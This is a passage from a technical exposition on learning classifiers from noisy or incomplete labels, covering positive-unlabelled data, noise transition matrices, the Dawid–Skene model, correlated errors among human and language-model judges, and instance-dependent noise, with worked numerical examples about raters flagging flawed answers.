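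A model that already represents the classes well reduces the need for labels in a similar way. Suppose a language model, trained on a large body of unlabelled text, computes a number that is low for correct answers and high for flawed ones. The learner then only has to find a cut-off, and the guarantee of 60 labels applies however long and varied the answers are. But the learner could just as easily find a cut-off for a number that mostly tracks how confident an answer sounds, and only labelled answers that are confident but wrong would expose the mistake.

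### Positive-unlabelled data: two explanations for the same records

In positive-unlabelled data, such as the records of the rater who reports only serious errors, a blank can mean that the answer has no serious error or that the rater missed one. Let π, the *class prior*, be the share of answers with a serious error, and let *c* be the share of those answers that the rater flags. The proportion of flagged answers gives only the product *c*π, so it can't determine *c* and π separately.

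The features of the answers may not settle the matter. Suppose the rater flags 100 of 1,000 answers, and 80 of the flagged answers cite no source. At least two explanations fit, even if the flagged errors are a random sample of all serious errors. The figures in brackets are the numbers of unsourced and sourced answers.

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of serious errors flagged, *c* | 50% | 25% |
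| Answers with a serious error | 200 (160 + 40) | 400 (320 + 80) |
| Other answers | 800 (400 + 400) | 600 (240 + 360) |
| Flagged | 100 (80 + 20) | 100 (80 + 20) |
| Not flagged | 900 (480 + 420) | 900 (480 + 420) |
| Serious errors among those not flagged | 100 (11%) | 300 (33%) |

The two explanations predict identical records, so more data of the same kind would not show which is correct. Any π from 10% to 70% fits the records equally well.

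*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) lists four assumptions that make π identifiable. The strongest is that the two classes never overlap. A weaker one is that some recognisable kind of example is always positive. For instance, if every answer that recommends a lethal dose is a serious error, and the rater flags half of those answers, then *c* is 50% and the first explanation is right. A more general version allows any function of the features to pick out the purely positive examples.

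The weakest of the four is *irreducibility*, the assumption that the distribution of negatives is not a mixture containing the distribution of positives. In the example, this selects π = 70%, because any smaller π would leave some unsourced answers among the rest. An estimator that assumes irreducibility therefore returns the largest share that fits the records, which would be far too high if the first explanation were true. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) points out that irreducibility fails if every example could belong to either class. This is likely when a classifier sees only crude features. Even when irreducibility holds, estimates of π can converge arbitrarily slowly, according to *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021).

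A company doesn't need to know π to rank answers by their probability of containing a serious error. The probability that the rater flags an answer is *c* times the probability that it contains a serious error, so unsourced answers are about three times as likely as sourced ones to contain a serious error under both explanations. The company can use this to choose which answers to send to a specialist first, but not to classify them, because the probability for an unsourced answer is 29% under the first explanation and 57% under the second. A company that knows *c* can divide the probability of a flag by *c*, or use the corrected loss. With *c* = 50%, a flagged answer gets a weight of 2 on the loss for "serious error" and −1 on the loss for "no serious error".

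### Two unlabelled sets

A learner can even do without individual labels if it has two sets of examples with different, known class proportions. Suppose 90% of the answers that users complain about are flawed, compared with 40% of some other batch, and that 74% of the first set and 44% of the second cite no source. If *p* is the unsourced share among flawed answers and *q* the share among correct ones, then

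0.9*p* + 0.1*q* = 0.74 and 0.4*p* + 0.6*q* = 0.44,

which gives *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2. One set would provide only one equation for two unknowns.

Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*, apply the same idea to the loss. They prove that a corrected loss for an arbitrary classifier is impossible with one unlabelled set and possible with two. If the sets contain shares θ and θ′ of positives, with θ > θ′, and the classifier will be used where the share is π, the weights are:

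| | Weight on the loss for "positive" | Weight on the loss for "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| First set | (1 − θ′)π / (θ − θ′) | −θ′(1 − π) / (θ − θ′) |
| Second set | −(1 − θ)π / (θ − θ′) | θ(1 − π) / (θ − θ′) |

With shares of 0.9 and 0.4 and π = 0.3, the weights are 0.36 and −0.56 for the first set, and −0.06 and 1.26 for the second. In an artificial test with these proportions, the resulting classifier was almost identical to one trained on the same number of labelled examples. If the first share were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the largest weight would rise from 1.26 to 3.5, so chance variation in the sample would have a larger effect. Like other corrected losses, this one can be used to test a finished classifier.

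The method requires flawed answers in one set to resemble those in the other. This may not hold for complaints, since users mostly report the flaws they notice. The proportions also have to be estimated, for example by auditing each set. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) requires only knowing which of two sets has more positives, but it has to assume irreducibility to estimate the proportions.

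Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) recover the two classes from any number of mixtures by applying a left inverse to the matrix of mixing proportions, so an ordinary unlabelled sample can be treated as one more mixture (*A Unified Empirical Risk Minimization Framework for Flexible N-Tuples Weak Supervision*).

### Raters who skip hard answers

Raters are more likely to skip answers they find hard to judge, and those answers may well contain more errors. What a learner can recover depends on whether skipping is related to something visible in the example or to its hidden class. In *Are labels informative in semi-supervised learning?*, Sportisse, Schmutz and colleagues (2023) give the example of doctors, who might leave poor-quality scans unlabelled because of something visible in the data, or label sick patients first because of the class itself.

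In the visible case, suppose the rater labels 90% of 800 easy answers and 25% of 200 hard ones, and the classifier can tell the two kinds apart. Serious errors occur in 5% of easy answers and 40% of hard ones, so the labelled answers include 36 serious errors among 720 easy answers and 20 among 50 hard ones. The error rate within each kind is still correct, so a sufficiently flexible classifier can learn the true class probabilities from the labelled answers alone. But the overall error rate among labelled answers is 7%, when the true rate is 12%. Dividing each count of errors by the labelling rate for its kind corrects this: 36/0.9 + 20/0.25 = 120 serious errors in 1,000 answers. Weighting each labelled answer by one divided by its labelling rate also corrects the training of a classifier too simple to treat the two kinds separately.

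Each labelled hard answer now counts as four, so estimates for hard answers are less precise. If the rater skipped every hard answer, no weighting would help. A strong student might still extend its supervisor's labels to those answers, but this would rest on an assumption about how hard answers resemble easy ones.

When skipping depends only on the hidden class, the labelled answers alone give the wrong class probabilities, but the blanks contain enough information to correct them. Suppose the rater labels 630 answers as correct and 180 as flawed, and leaves 190 blank. Among the labelled answers, 20% of the correct ones and 80% of the flawed ones are unsourced. Because skipping depends only on the class, the same shares hold among the blanks. If 110 blanks are unsourced, then 120 of the 190 blanks must be flawed. The rater therefore labelled 180 of 300 flawed answers, or 60%, and 630 of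 700 correct ones, or 90%. Sportisse and colleagues prove that the full distribution is identifiable in this case. They weight each labelled example by 1/φ, where φ is the labelling rate for its class, which gives 1.67 for flawed answers and 1.11 for correct ones here. The calculation needs labelled examples of both classes, which positive-unlabelled data lack, and features whose distribution differs between the classes.

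The pattern of skipping can even help a learner find the boundary between classes, because if a rater skips mainly borderline answers, the blanks cluster around it. *Informative missingness and its implications in semi-supervised learning* (Wu, Wang and McLachlan, 2025) describes cases where a learner that models the skipping correctly does better than one with every label. The gain is largest when labels are few, the classes overlap moderately and skipping depends strongly on uncertainty or class. But real raters also skip because they are tired or bored, and a model that treats those blanks as borderline answers would put the boundary in the wrong place.

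When a rater reports only serious errors and catches some more often than others, the flagging rate can still rank answers correctly by their chance of containing one. Bekker and Davis describe a model in which the rater is more likely to flag a positive example (here, an answer with a serious error) the less it resembles a negative one. Suppose the rater catches 80% of serious errors among answers with a 90% chance of one, and 20% among answers with a 50% chance. The flagging rates are then 72% and 10%, which exaggerate the difference but keep the order. The model's assumption fails for errors that are plain to a more capable model but not to the rater. If a certain kind of polished answer almost always contains a serious error, and the rater catches only 5% of them, these answers are flagged about 5% of the time and rank below those with a 50% chance.

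Skipping can also depend on both the visible example and the hidden class. Among the 200 hard answers, the rater labelled 50 and found 20 serious errors. If the rater skipped at random within this group, 40% of the hard answers contain a serious error. But if the rater skipped the other 150 because something seemed wrong that they couldn't identify, nearly all of those might contain one. The records alone are consistent with any share from 10% to 85%. A rater may also skip for a reason that they can see but that is missing from the classifier's features. Skipping that looks harmless to the rater then depends on the hidden class, given the classifier's features.

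Sportisse and colleagues offer a test for whether labelling rates differ between classes, but it assumes that only the class affects skipping. A more direct check is to have a specialist label a random sample of the skipped answers. Labelling 50 of the 150 would be enough to estimate the share of serious errors among all the hard answers to within about 10 percentage points.

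## Finding the mixing matrix when it is unknown

Suppose a rater marks 82% of a group of answers "correct". If the rater never makes mistakes, 82% of the answers are correct. If the rater gives the wrong label 10% of the time, 90% are correct, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Both explanations predict the same records, so the records alone cannot identify *T*. Training a network to estimate *T* and the clean probabilities η together doesn't solve this problem. With enough data, the network learns the correct product *T*η, but many pairs of factors have the same product, as *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) points out.

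### What a wrong matrix does to the correction

If a company builds the corrected loss from a wrong matrix, whose left inverse is *R̂*, the expected weights on the ordinary losses are *R̂T*η instead of η, and collecting more labels does not shrink this bias. The two-button rater passes 30% of flawed answers and flags 10% of correct ones, so in a group where half the answers are flawed, this rater flags 40%. A company that assumes a 20% miss rate will estimate that 43% of the answers are flawed, from (0.40 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), and one that assumes a 40% miss rate will estimate 60%.

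Small errors in *T* matter more when the rater is noisier. If the company thinks this rater flags 5% of correct answers but the rater actually flags 10%, the company's estimate of the share of flawed answers in the group rises from 50% to 54%. For a rater who passes half of the flawed answers and flags 30% of the correct ones, assuming 25% instead of 30% raises the estimate from 50% to 60%.

The records can rule out a matrix with too much noise, but not one with too little. A rater with a 40% miss rate could flag at most 60% of any kind of answer, so if the rater flags 68% of the answers that cite no source, the miss rate must be below 40%. But the identity matrix, which represents a perfect rater, fits any records, so a good fit to the observed labels is not evidence that they are clean.

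### Anchor points and irreducibility

An *anchor point* is an example that certainly belongs to one class. Its class probabilities are 1 for that class and 0 for the others, so *T*η is the column of *T* for that class. For example, if every answer that cites a non-existent paper is flawed, and the rater flags 70% of such answers, then the column for flawed answers is (0.7, 0.3).

A developer who doesn't know any anchor points can search for them. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) describes the usual method, which is to train a classifier on the observed labels and then take, for each class, the example with the highest predicted probability of receiving that label. This works only if members of the class receive its label more often than members of any other class do. The search returns an example for every class even when the data contain no anchor points.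 *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) shows that the estimate is then *TL* instead of *T*, where the columns of *L* are the true class probabilities of the chosen examples.

If the best candidates for flawed answers are 90% likely to be flawed, and the best candidates for correct answers are 95% likely to be correct, the two-button rater's estimated miss rate is 36% instead of 30%, and the estimated rate of false flags is 13% instead of 10%. The corrected classifier is then overconfident. It gives a 100% chance of a flaw to an answer whose true chance is 90%, and a 0% chance to one whose true chance is 5%. Sampling error has the opposite effect on the estimates. It makes the rater look better than they are, because the highest of many rough estimates is usually too high.

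Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, relax the requirement for two classes. They started from a detector that has to tell neutrons from gamma rays. Nobody can collect a pure sample of neutrons to train it, because the nuclear reactions that emit neutrons also emit gamma rays. In the same way, the answers marked "flawed" are a mixture of flawed and correct ones, and so are the answers marked "correct". Suppose they break down as follows:

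| Kind of answer | Share of answers marked "flawed" | Share of answers marked "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a non-existent paper | 40% | 5% |
| Cites nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Matches the textbook | 10% | 45% |

The method takes the smallest ratio between the columns in each direction, here *a* = 5/40 = 0.125 and *b* = 10/45 = 0.22. The share of wrong labels is *a*(1 − *b*)/(1 − *ab*) = 10% among answers marked "correct" and *b*(1 − *a*)/(1 − *ab*) = 20% among those marked "flawed". If the rater marked half of all answers "flawed", the rater misses 11% of flawed answers and flags 18% of correct ones.

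This calculation assumes that the two shares of wrong labels add up to less than 1. Without this assumption, swapping the class names would fit the data equally well. The classes must also be *mutually irreducible*, which means that neither class's distribution is a mixture containing the other's. Anchor points for both classes guarantee this, but it is enough for each class to become arbitrarily more common than the other somewhere in the data. Two bell curves of equal width meet the condition, although no example is certain. If one curve is twice as wide as the other, the condition fails. With the centres two of the narrower curve's standard deviations apart, the method would estimate that 26% of the wider class's labels are wrong even if all of them were right. At four standard deviations, the figure is 3.5%.

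Blanchard and colleagues prove that their solution always has the most label noise that the records allow. They also prove that any method must return this solution if it works for every pair of distributions, treats the classes alike and is stable under small changes in the noise. Assuming mutual irreducibility therefore amounts to choosing the noisiest explanation. When the features are crude, this carries the same risk as it does in positive-unlabelled data. *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (2017) extends the approach to more than two classes and to sets of candidate labels.

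### Expert audits

The most direct way to find *T* is to have experts label a random sample of the answers and count how the rater labelled each class. Rare classes make this expensive. If 5% of answers contain a serious error, an audit of 1,000 answers will include about 50 such answers. A miss rate of 50% estimated from these has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points, so the right multiplier for the company's recorded serious errors could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.8.

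If a company saves experts' time by sending them only the answers on which two raters disagree, it will miss the errors the raters share. Suppose two raters agree on 800 answers and disagree on 200. An expert reviews all 200 disagreements and a random 80 of the agreements, and finds that both raters were wrong on 8 of the 80. The expert sampled a tenth of the agreements, so both raters were probably wrong on about 80 of the 800.

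Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, build an estimator on this principle. Every item has an automatic score, a random sample also has labels from ordinary raters, and a random part of that sample has an expert's label *A*. Let *g* be a prediction of the expert's label from the automatic score and other features, and *h* a better prediction that also uses the raters' labels. If an item has a probability *r*₁ of entering the sample and, once there, a probability *r*₂ of reaching the expert, its estimated label is

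*g* + (*h* − *g*)/*r*₁ + (*A* − *h*)/(*r*₁*r*₂).

The second term applies only to items in the sample, and the third only to items the expert labelled. On average the estimate equals the expert's label, even if the predictions are poor and the raters make the same mistakes. This holds only if every item has a known, non-zero chance of review. Better predictions reduce the variance. In simulations and in tests on Wikipedia comments, the error was 10–17% lower than with the expert labels alone, provided the raters' labels carried some information. With *r*₁ = 10% and *r*₂ = 25%, each expert correction is multiplied by 40, so the method is better for estimating proportions and trends than for correcting individual labels.

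Expert labels can also be wrong, although an audit treats them as correct. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong references affect about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a widely used set of human judgements on steps in mathematical solutions.

### Several raters: the Dawid–Skene model

The model that Dawid and Skene built for patient records replaces the expert with several ordinary raters. Rater *w* has a mixing matrix *T*^*w*, a share *p*_j of examples belongs to class *j*, and the raters' errors are independent given the true class. The probability of a set of labels *o*₁, …, *o*_m for one answer is then

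P(*o*₁, …, *o*_m) = Σ_j *p*_j · *T*¹(*o*₁, *j*) · … · *T*^*m*(*o*_m, *j*).

Anyone who knew the true classes could find the matrices by counting, and anyone who knew the matrices could work out the probable classes. Expectation-maximisation alternates between the two:

1. Give each answer starting class probabilities equal to the shares of its votes.
2. Estimate the matrices (the M-step). Set *p*_j to the average probability of class *j*, and set *T*^*w*(*i*, *j*) to the total probability of class *j* among the answers that rater *w* marked *i*, divided by its total among all the answers that rater *w* labelled.
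3. Recompute each answer's class probabilities (the E-step), making the probability of class *j* proportional to *p*_j · *T*¹(*o*₁, *j*) · … · *T*^*m*(*o*_m, *j*).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose the two classes are equally common, one rater is right 90% of the time, and two others are each right 60% of the time. If the first marks an answer "flawed" and the others mark it "correct", the odds of a flaw are 9 × (4/6)² = 4 to 1.

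Expectation-maximisation can converge to a local optimum because maximising the likelihood is not a convex problem, although Dawid and Skene called the algorithm slow but sure. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) compute a starting point from statistics on how labels occur together, and prove that running expectation-maximisation from there reaches the best possible rate of convergence up to a logarithmic factor. The algorithm in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) reaches an optimal rate without iteration, which suggests that most of the accuracy comes from a good starting point.

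### Why three raters suffice and two do not

Suppose there are two classes and each rater errs equally often on both. If rater *w* is right with probability *a*_w, let *s*_w = 2*a*_w − 1. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 + *s*₁*s*₂)/2, so we can learn only the product *s*₁*s*₂ from how often they agree. For example, two raters who agree on 68% of answers could both be 80% accurate, or one could be 95% accurate and the other 70%.

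A third rater adds two more products, which is enough to solve for all three. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66% of the time, and 2 and 3 agree 62% of the time. The products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

*s*₁² = (*s*₁*s*₂)(*s*₁*s*₃)/(*s*₂*s*₃) = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64.

This gives *s*₁ = 0.8, and the three accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. The negative root gives 10%, 20% and 30%, which fit the data equally well, so choosing the positive root requires assuming that the raters do better than chance.

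If raters err at different rates on the two classes, two raters leave five unknowns: two error rates each, and the share of flawed answers. Their labels provide only three independent frequencies. Three raters provide seven frequencies for seven unknowns. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) extends the result from two classes to *k*, using a theorem Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s. The *Kruskal rank* of a mixing matrix is the largest number *r* for which every set of *r* columns is linearly independent. Three raters' matrices are identifiable, apart from the names of the classes, if their Kruskal ranks add up to at least 2*k* + 2. A reconstructible matrix has Kruskal rank *k*, so three of them always meet the condition. The paper also proves that two labels drawn from the same unknown matrix are not enough to identify it.

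With three classes the threshold is 8, so the third rater can have only two possible answers, as long as no two classes have the same column. *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) applies the theorem to labellers who record sets of candidates, by dividing the labellers into three groups and treating each group as one rater.

Most datasets have only one label per example. Liu and colleagues describe using the labels of an example's two nearest neighbours as substitutes for additional labels, assuming that all three examples belong to the same class. In one study, more than 99% of examples met this assumption when the features were learned from clean labels, but closer to 80% did when the features were learned from noisy labels. The method also requires the label errors to be independent, but a rater who is fooled by one polished answer may also be fooled by its neighbours.

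*A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents Relabeler, a system that corrects labels when they conflict with those of similar examples. It cut the share of wrong labels from 40% to 14% on news articles but only to 36% on computer code. One likely reason is that a small change can break a program while leaving it similar to a working one.

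### When raters make the same mistakes

Three independent raters who are each right 70% of the time reach 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% accuracy by majority vote. If they always err together, the vote stays at 70%.

Shared mistakes also bias the Dawid–Skene model, because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose these three always give the same label and are right 70% of the time, while two independent raters are each right 80% of the time. The model estimates that the three are 100% accurate, so it uses their label every time. It then estimates the accuracy of the other two from how often each agrees with the three, which is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%.

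A common way to measure the damage is the *effective number* of raters. If *n* raters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

*n*_eff = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

This is the number of independent raters whose average error rate would vary by the same amount. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many raters one adds.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the majority answer among 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth only 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models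 agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The three most similar pairs each combined models from two different developers, so mixing developers would not have solved the problem.

Panels of ten people did better, with between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on Kohli's three sentence-judging datasets. But Kohli simulated these panels by drawing labels at random from the same pool of people that defined the right answers. The simulation cannot reveal misconceptions that particular raters share across items, and it probably makes the humans look better than they are. Ambiguous items don't explain the models' result, since the nine models had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

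Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 could pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes, while ten judges built from five smaller models were equivalent to about 3.5. Combining the frontier and small models gave 3.8 effective votes, yet the combined panel was slightly less accurate than the three frontier models alone (91.5% against 93.3%). The effective number of votes measures how much independent information a panel has, so a few very accurate judges can still be more accurate than a panel with more effective votes.

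Human raters' errors can become correlated too. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and found that workers who check a model's suggested label tend to confirm it if it looks plausible. Workers who fear losing pay also give the answer they think the client wants. Both habits raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

Voting methods more sophisticated than a simple majority recover little of the accuracy lost when judges make correlated errors. In Kohli's main test, Dawid–Skene scored 70.7%, slightly below the simple majority, and on another dataset it beat the majority by 0.8 points. Weighting judges by their correlations helped on one dataset and hurt on another. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted labels, which can reveal shared mistakes directly. With three raters and two classes, this requires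 using the trusted labels to estimate how often each of the eight possible label combinations occurs for each class. Doing so takes more expert labels than estimating each rater's matrix separately, but it doesn't require assuming that raters err independently.

### Error, or real ambiguity?

Raters can also disagree because an answer is hard to judge or has more than one reasonable label. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from survey research:

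recorded label = true label + difficulty of the item + habits of the rater + noise of the occasion.

If most raters have trouble with the same item, the item is probably difficult. A rater who differs from the others in a consistent way has a habit, and one who labels the same item differently on Monday and Friday shows occasional noise. Chew and colleagues found evidence of all three in a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by several raters. The distinction matters because clearer instructions may help with difficult items but not with tired raters. Separating habit from occasional noise requires the same rater to label some items twice, and few datasets include these repeat labels.

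Variation in difficulty also breaks the independence that Dawid and Skene assumed. Suppose every rater gets the easy half of the answers right and guesses on the other half. Each rater is 75% accurate, and any two agree on 75% of answers. The calculation from agreement rates gives *s* = √0.5 and an accuracy of 85%, which is too high even though the raters share no misconception. A majority vote of three is still right only 75% of the time, because voting doesn't help with guesses.

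So far, we have assumed that each answer has one true label. The framework from Chew and colleagues also covers tasks where each annotator has their own true label, such as deciding whether a remark is offensive, and it includes a test of which assumption fits a dataset better. Munir and colleagues argue that "ground truth" always results from choices about whom to ask and how to combine their answers. Their argument is persuasive for offensiveness, but much less so for computer code.

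When experts disagree, the meaning of "clean label" depends on the task. If the question has a correct answer, the experts are just more accurate raters with mixing matrices of their own. If nobody can check the answer independently, a company can define the clean label as the verdict of a fixed procedure, such as a vote of three specialists followed by discussion. Chew and Williams take this approach for subjective tasks. They note that the result measures something beyond the procedure only if the procedure itself captures it. Alternatively, the company can use the distribution of the experts' opinions as the target instead of a single label.

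The mixing matrix depends on what the company treats as the truth. Suppose 60% of experts consider a certain kind of answer a serious error and 40% a minor one, and a rater's labels split in the same proportions. If the company takes the experts' majority view as the truth, every such answer is a serious error, and the rater mislabels 40% of them as minor. Correcting for this turns the 60–40 split into 100–0. If the target is instead the distribution of expert opinion, the rater's labels already match it and need no correction.

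## Random and systematic errors by annotators

A rater may judge history answers well but medical answers badly, or approve any answer that has footnotes. The chance of a wrong label then depends on the answer as well as its true class, which is called *instance-dependent noise*. The mixing matrix becomes a function *T*(*x*) of the answer *x*, and the observed class probabilities are *T*(*x*)η(*x*).

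### A separate matrix for every example

Suppose a rater with two buttons, "flawed" and "correct", flags 70% of the answers of some kind. At least three explanations fit:

| True share of flawed answers | Flawed answers the rater passes | Correct answers the rater flags |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 30% | 0% (there are none) |
| 0% | 0% (there are none) | 70% |

If the rater had one fixed matrix, we could use other answers to rule out some of these explanations. Under the third explanation, the rater flags 70% of correct answers and flawed ones at least as often, so they would flag at least 70% of every kind of answer. If they flagged only 10% of some kind, the third explanation would be false. But if each kind of answer has its own matrix, we can't learn anything about the errors in one kind from the records for another.

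The same construction works for any number of classes. Given any clean labelling, we can set the column of *T*(*x*) for the true class equal to the observed label frequencies for *x*, which fits the records perfectly. Every observed labelling is therefore compatible with every clean one, however much data the learner has.

Anchor points, which identify a fixed matrix, do not solve this problem. Im and Grigas (2023) prove this in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, using three kinds of example. If the examples are answers that a rater checks for flaws, the first kind is always flawed, the second is always correct, and the third can be either. In one case, 62.5% of the third kind are flawed and the rater misses 20% of those. In another, 37.5% are flawed and the rater wrongly flags 20% of the correct ones. The rater flags half of these answers in both cases,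 so a learner can only guess which case it faces. A wrong guess lowers accuracy on the third kind by 25 percentage points.

More generally, let ρ be an upper limit on the sum of the two error rates for any example. Im and Grigas show that no method can guarantee an error rate within ρ/16 of the best possible, even with unlimited data. Ordinary training that ignores the noise gets within 3ρ of the best classifier available to it. They call ordinary training optimal because both bounds are proportional to ρ, but the constants differ by a factor of 48. At ρ = 10%, the bounds are 0.6 points and 30 points, so they do not rule out a much better method.

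### Forty per cent at random, or ten per cent every time

A rater's overall accuracy is a poor guide to what a model will learn from their labels. Suppose half of all answers are flawed, and an expert could classify every answer with certainty. One rater mislabels a random 40% of answers. Another never checks citations, so they approve every answer that cites a non-existent paper. These answers are all flawed and make up 10% of the total, and the rater labels the rest correctly.

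The random rater flags 60% of flawed answers and 40% of correct ones. With unlimited data, a learner that predicts the more frequent label for each kind of answer classifies every answer correctly. The same learner, trained on the careless rater's labels, classifies answers with invented citations as correct, so its accuracy is 90%, and more labels from that rater only increase its confidence in those wrong predictions.

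The random rater's labels are worse when there are few of them. With 25 labels for each kind of answer, the majority label is right for 85% of kinds, which is less than the careless rater achieves with one label per kind. With 101 labels per kind, the figure rises to 98%.

Correcting for the careless rater's average error rate fails, as it did for the rater who was worse at medicine than at history. The careless rater passes 20% of flawed answers overall, so the correction multiplies the recorded share of flawed answers by 1.25. This gives the right total of 50%, but the recorded share among answers with invented citations is zero, and multiplying it by 1.25 leaves it at zero.

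Zhu and colleagues prove one bound that applies to both raters. Suppose the true top class keeps more than a share κ of its lead on all but a fraction ε of examples. Ordinary training then has an excess error of at most ε, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. For the random rater, ε is 0 and κ is just under 0.2, so the noise only increases the amount of data needed. For the careless rater, ε is 10%, and no amount of data removes that term. With two classes, no method can guarantee an excess error below ε/2, and even reaching ε/2 would require knowing which examples have bad labels and guessing at random on them.

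### Conditions that restore the guarantees

Learning becomes possible again if the errors vary from example to example in a restricted way. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, study the case where the rater flips the label of *x* with a probability *f*(*x*) that is below one half on every example and doesn't depend on the class. If η(*x*) is the clean probability of a flaw, the observed probability minus one half is

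(1 − 2*f*(*x*)) · (η(*x*) − ½).

The first factor is positive, so the more likely class stays the more likely label. A wrong prediction adds 1 − 2*f*(*x*) times as much excess error on the observed labels as on the clean ones. The excess error on clean labels is therefore at most the excess error on observed labels divided by 1 − 2*f*_max, where *f*_max is the highest flip rate. This limit is 1.25 times the excess error on observed labels if the highest rate is 10%, 5 times if it is 40% and 50 times if it is 49%. Menon and colleagues also give a bound that is less sensitive to *f*_max when the noisiest examples are rare, but it shrinks more slowly as the data grow.

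The requirement that both classes have the same flip rate matters when the true class is uncertain. A rater who passes 30% of flawed answers and never flags correct ones errs less than half the time on either class. But among answers with a 55% chance of a flaw, this rater flags only 38.5%, so the most likely label changes from "flawed" to "correct".

The guarantee also holds only for a cut-off of one half. Suppose a company wants a specialist to see every answer with more than a 20% chance of a flaw. If it estimates that chance from the rater's labels, the cut-off should be 26% where the rater errs 10% of the time and 44% where the rater errs 40% of the time. The company therefore can't set the right cut-off unless it knows the rater's error rate for each answer.

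A related assumption, *Massart noise*, is that the true class follows a fixed rule and the flip rate can vary in any way between examples, up to a bound *b* below one half. The best rule can then be identified with enough data, but finding it may take too much computation. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020) reports that this was a problem even for *halfspaces*, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of the features with a cut-off. The fast algorithms known at the time guaranteed only that the learned rule would disagree with at most slightly more than a share *b* of the labels. If a rater flips 40% of labels on a small, unknown set of answers and none elsewhere, the best rule might disagree with 1% of all labels, but these algorithms would only guarantee a rule that disagrees with at most about 40%.

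*Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) proves a limit for a broad class of algorithms, those that learn from averages over the data instead of from individual examples. No efficient algorithm in this class can get its error below *b*, even if the overwhelming majority of examples have no noise. The result concerns the worst possible distribution of examples, so a particular dataset may be much easier.

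Menon and colleagues' other condition ties the rater's error rate to difficulty. The rater may err at different rates on the two classes, but each rate must be highest where the clean probability is near one half and fall as cases become clearer. If how the two rates differ is also restricted, the observed probabilities rank examples in the same order as the clean ones. A company could use them to rank answers for review, though it still wouldn't know where to put the cut-off. If the clean probability is also an increasing function of a weighted sum of the features, an algorithm called the Isotron can learn it efficiently.

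This condition fits a tired rater who makes mistakes on close calls, but not a rater who never checks citations. An answer that cites an invented paper is a clear case for anyone who looks the paper up, but this rater misjudges it every time. The condition is about how uncertain the true class is, which can be very different from how hard the answer is for the rater to judge.

Collecting more labels for each example can also restore a guarantee. According to *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023), a problem with *k* classes is identifiable only with at least 2*k* − 1 noisy labels per example, or five labels for three classes and 199 for a hundred. As before, the raters' errors must be independent, so the guarantee doesn't hold if the raters all fail to check citations.

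### Human errors depend on the example

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, tested whether real annotators make class-conditional errors. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the training photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and treated the original labels as correct. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 photograph. Individually they were wrong on about 18% of the photographs, and a majority vote reduced this to 9%. One worker labelled each CIFAR-100 photograph, and 40% of those labels were wrong. The two relabelled datasets are together called *CIFAR-N*.

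The team divided the CIFAR-10 photographs of each class into five clusters of similar images, and measured how often workers chose each wrong label in each cluster. They then generated artificial errors with the same average mixing matrix. If workers' errors depended only on the class, the two patterns would differ only by chance, but a statistical test put the probability of so large a difference at about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. That figure is too low, because the test treats repeated measurements of the same photographs as separate evidence. Even so, the error rates clearly differ between clusters, so the conclusion that errors depend on more than the class is still convincing. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, reports the same result from a similar test on the clothing photographs of Clothing1M.

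Errors of this kind can be harder to learn from. The next table gives the accuracy of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong. The human labels are the "worst" set, which uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one.

| Method | Artificial errors, same average matrix | Human errors |
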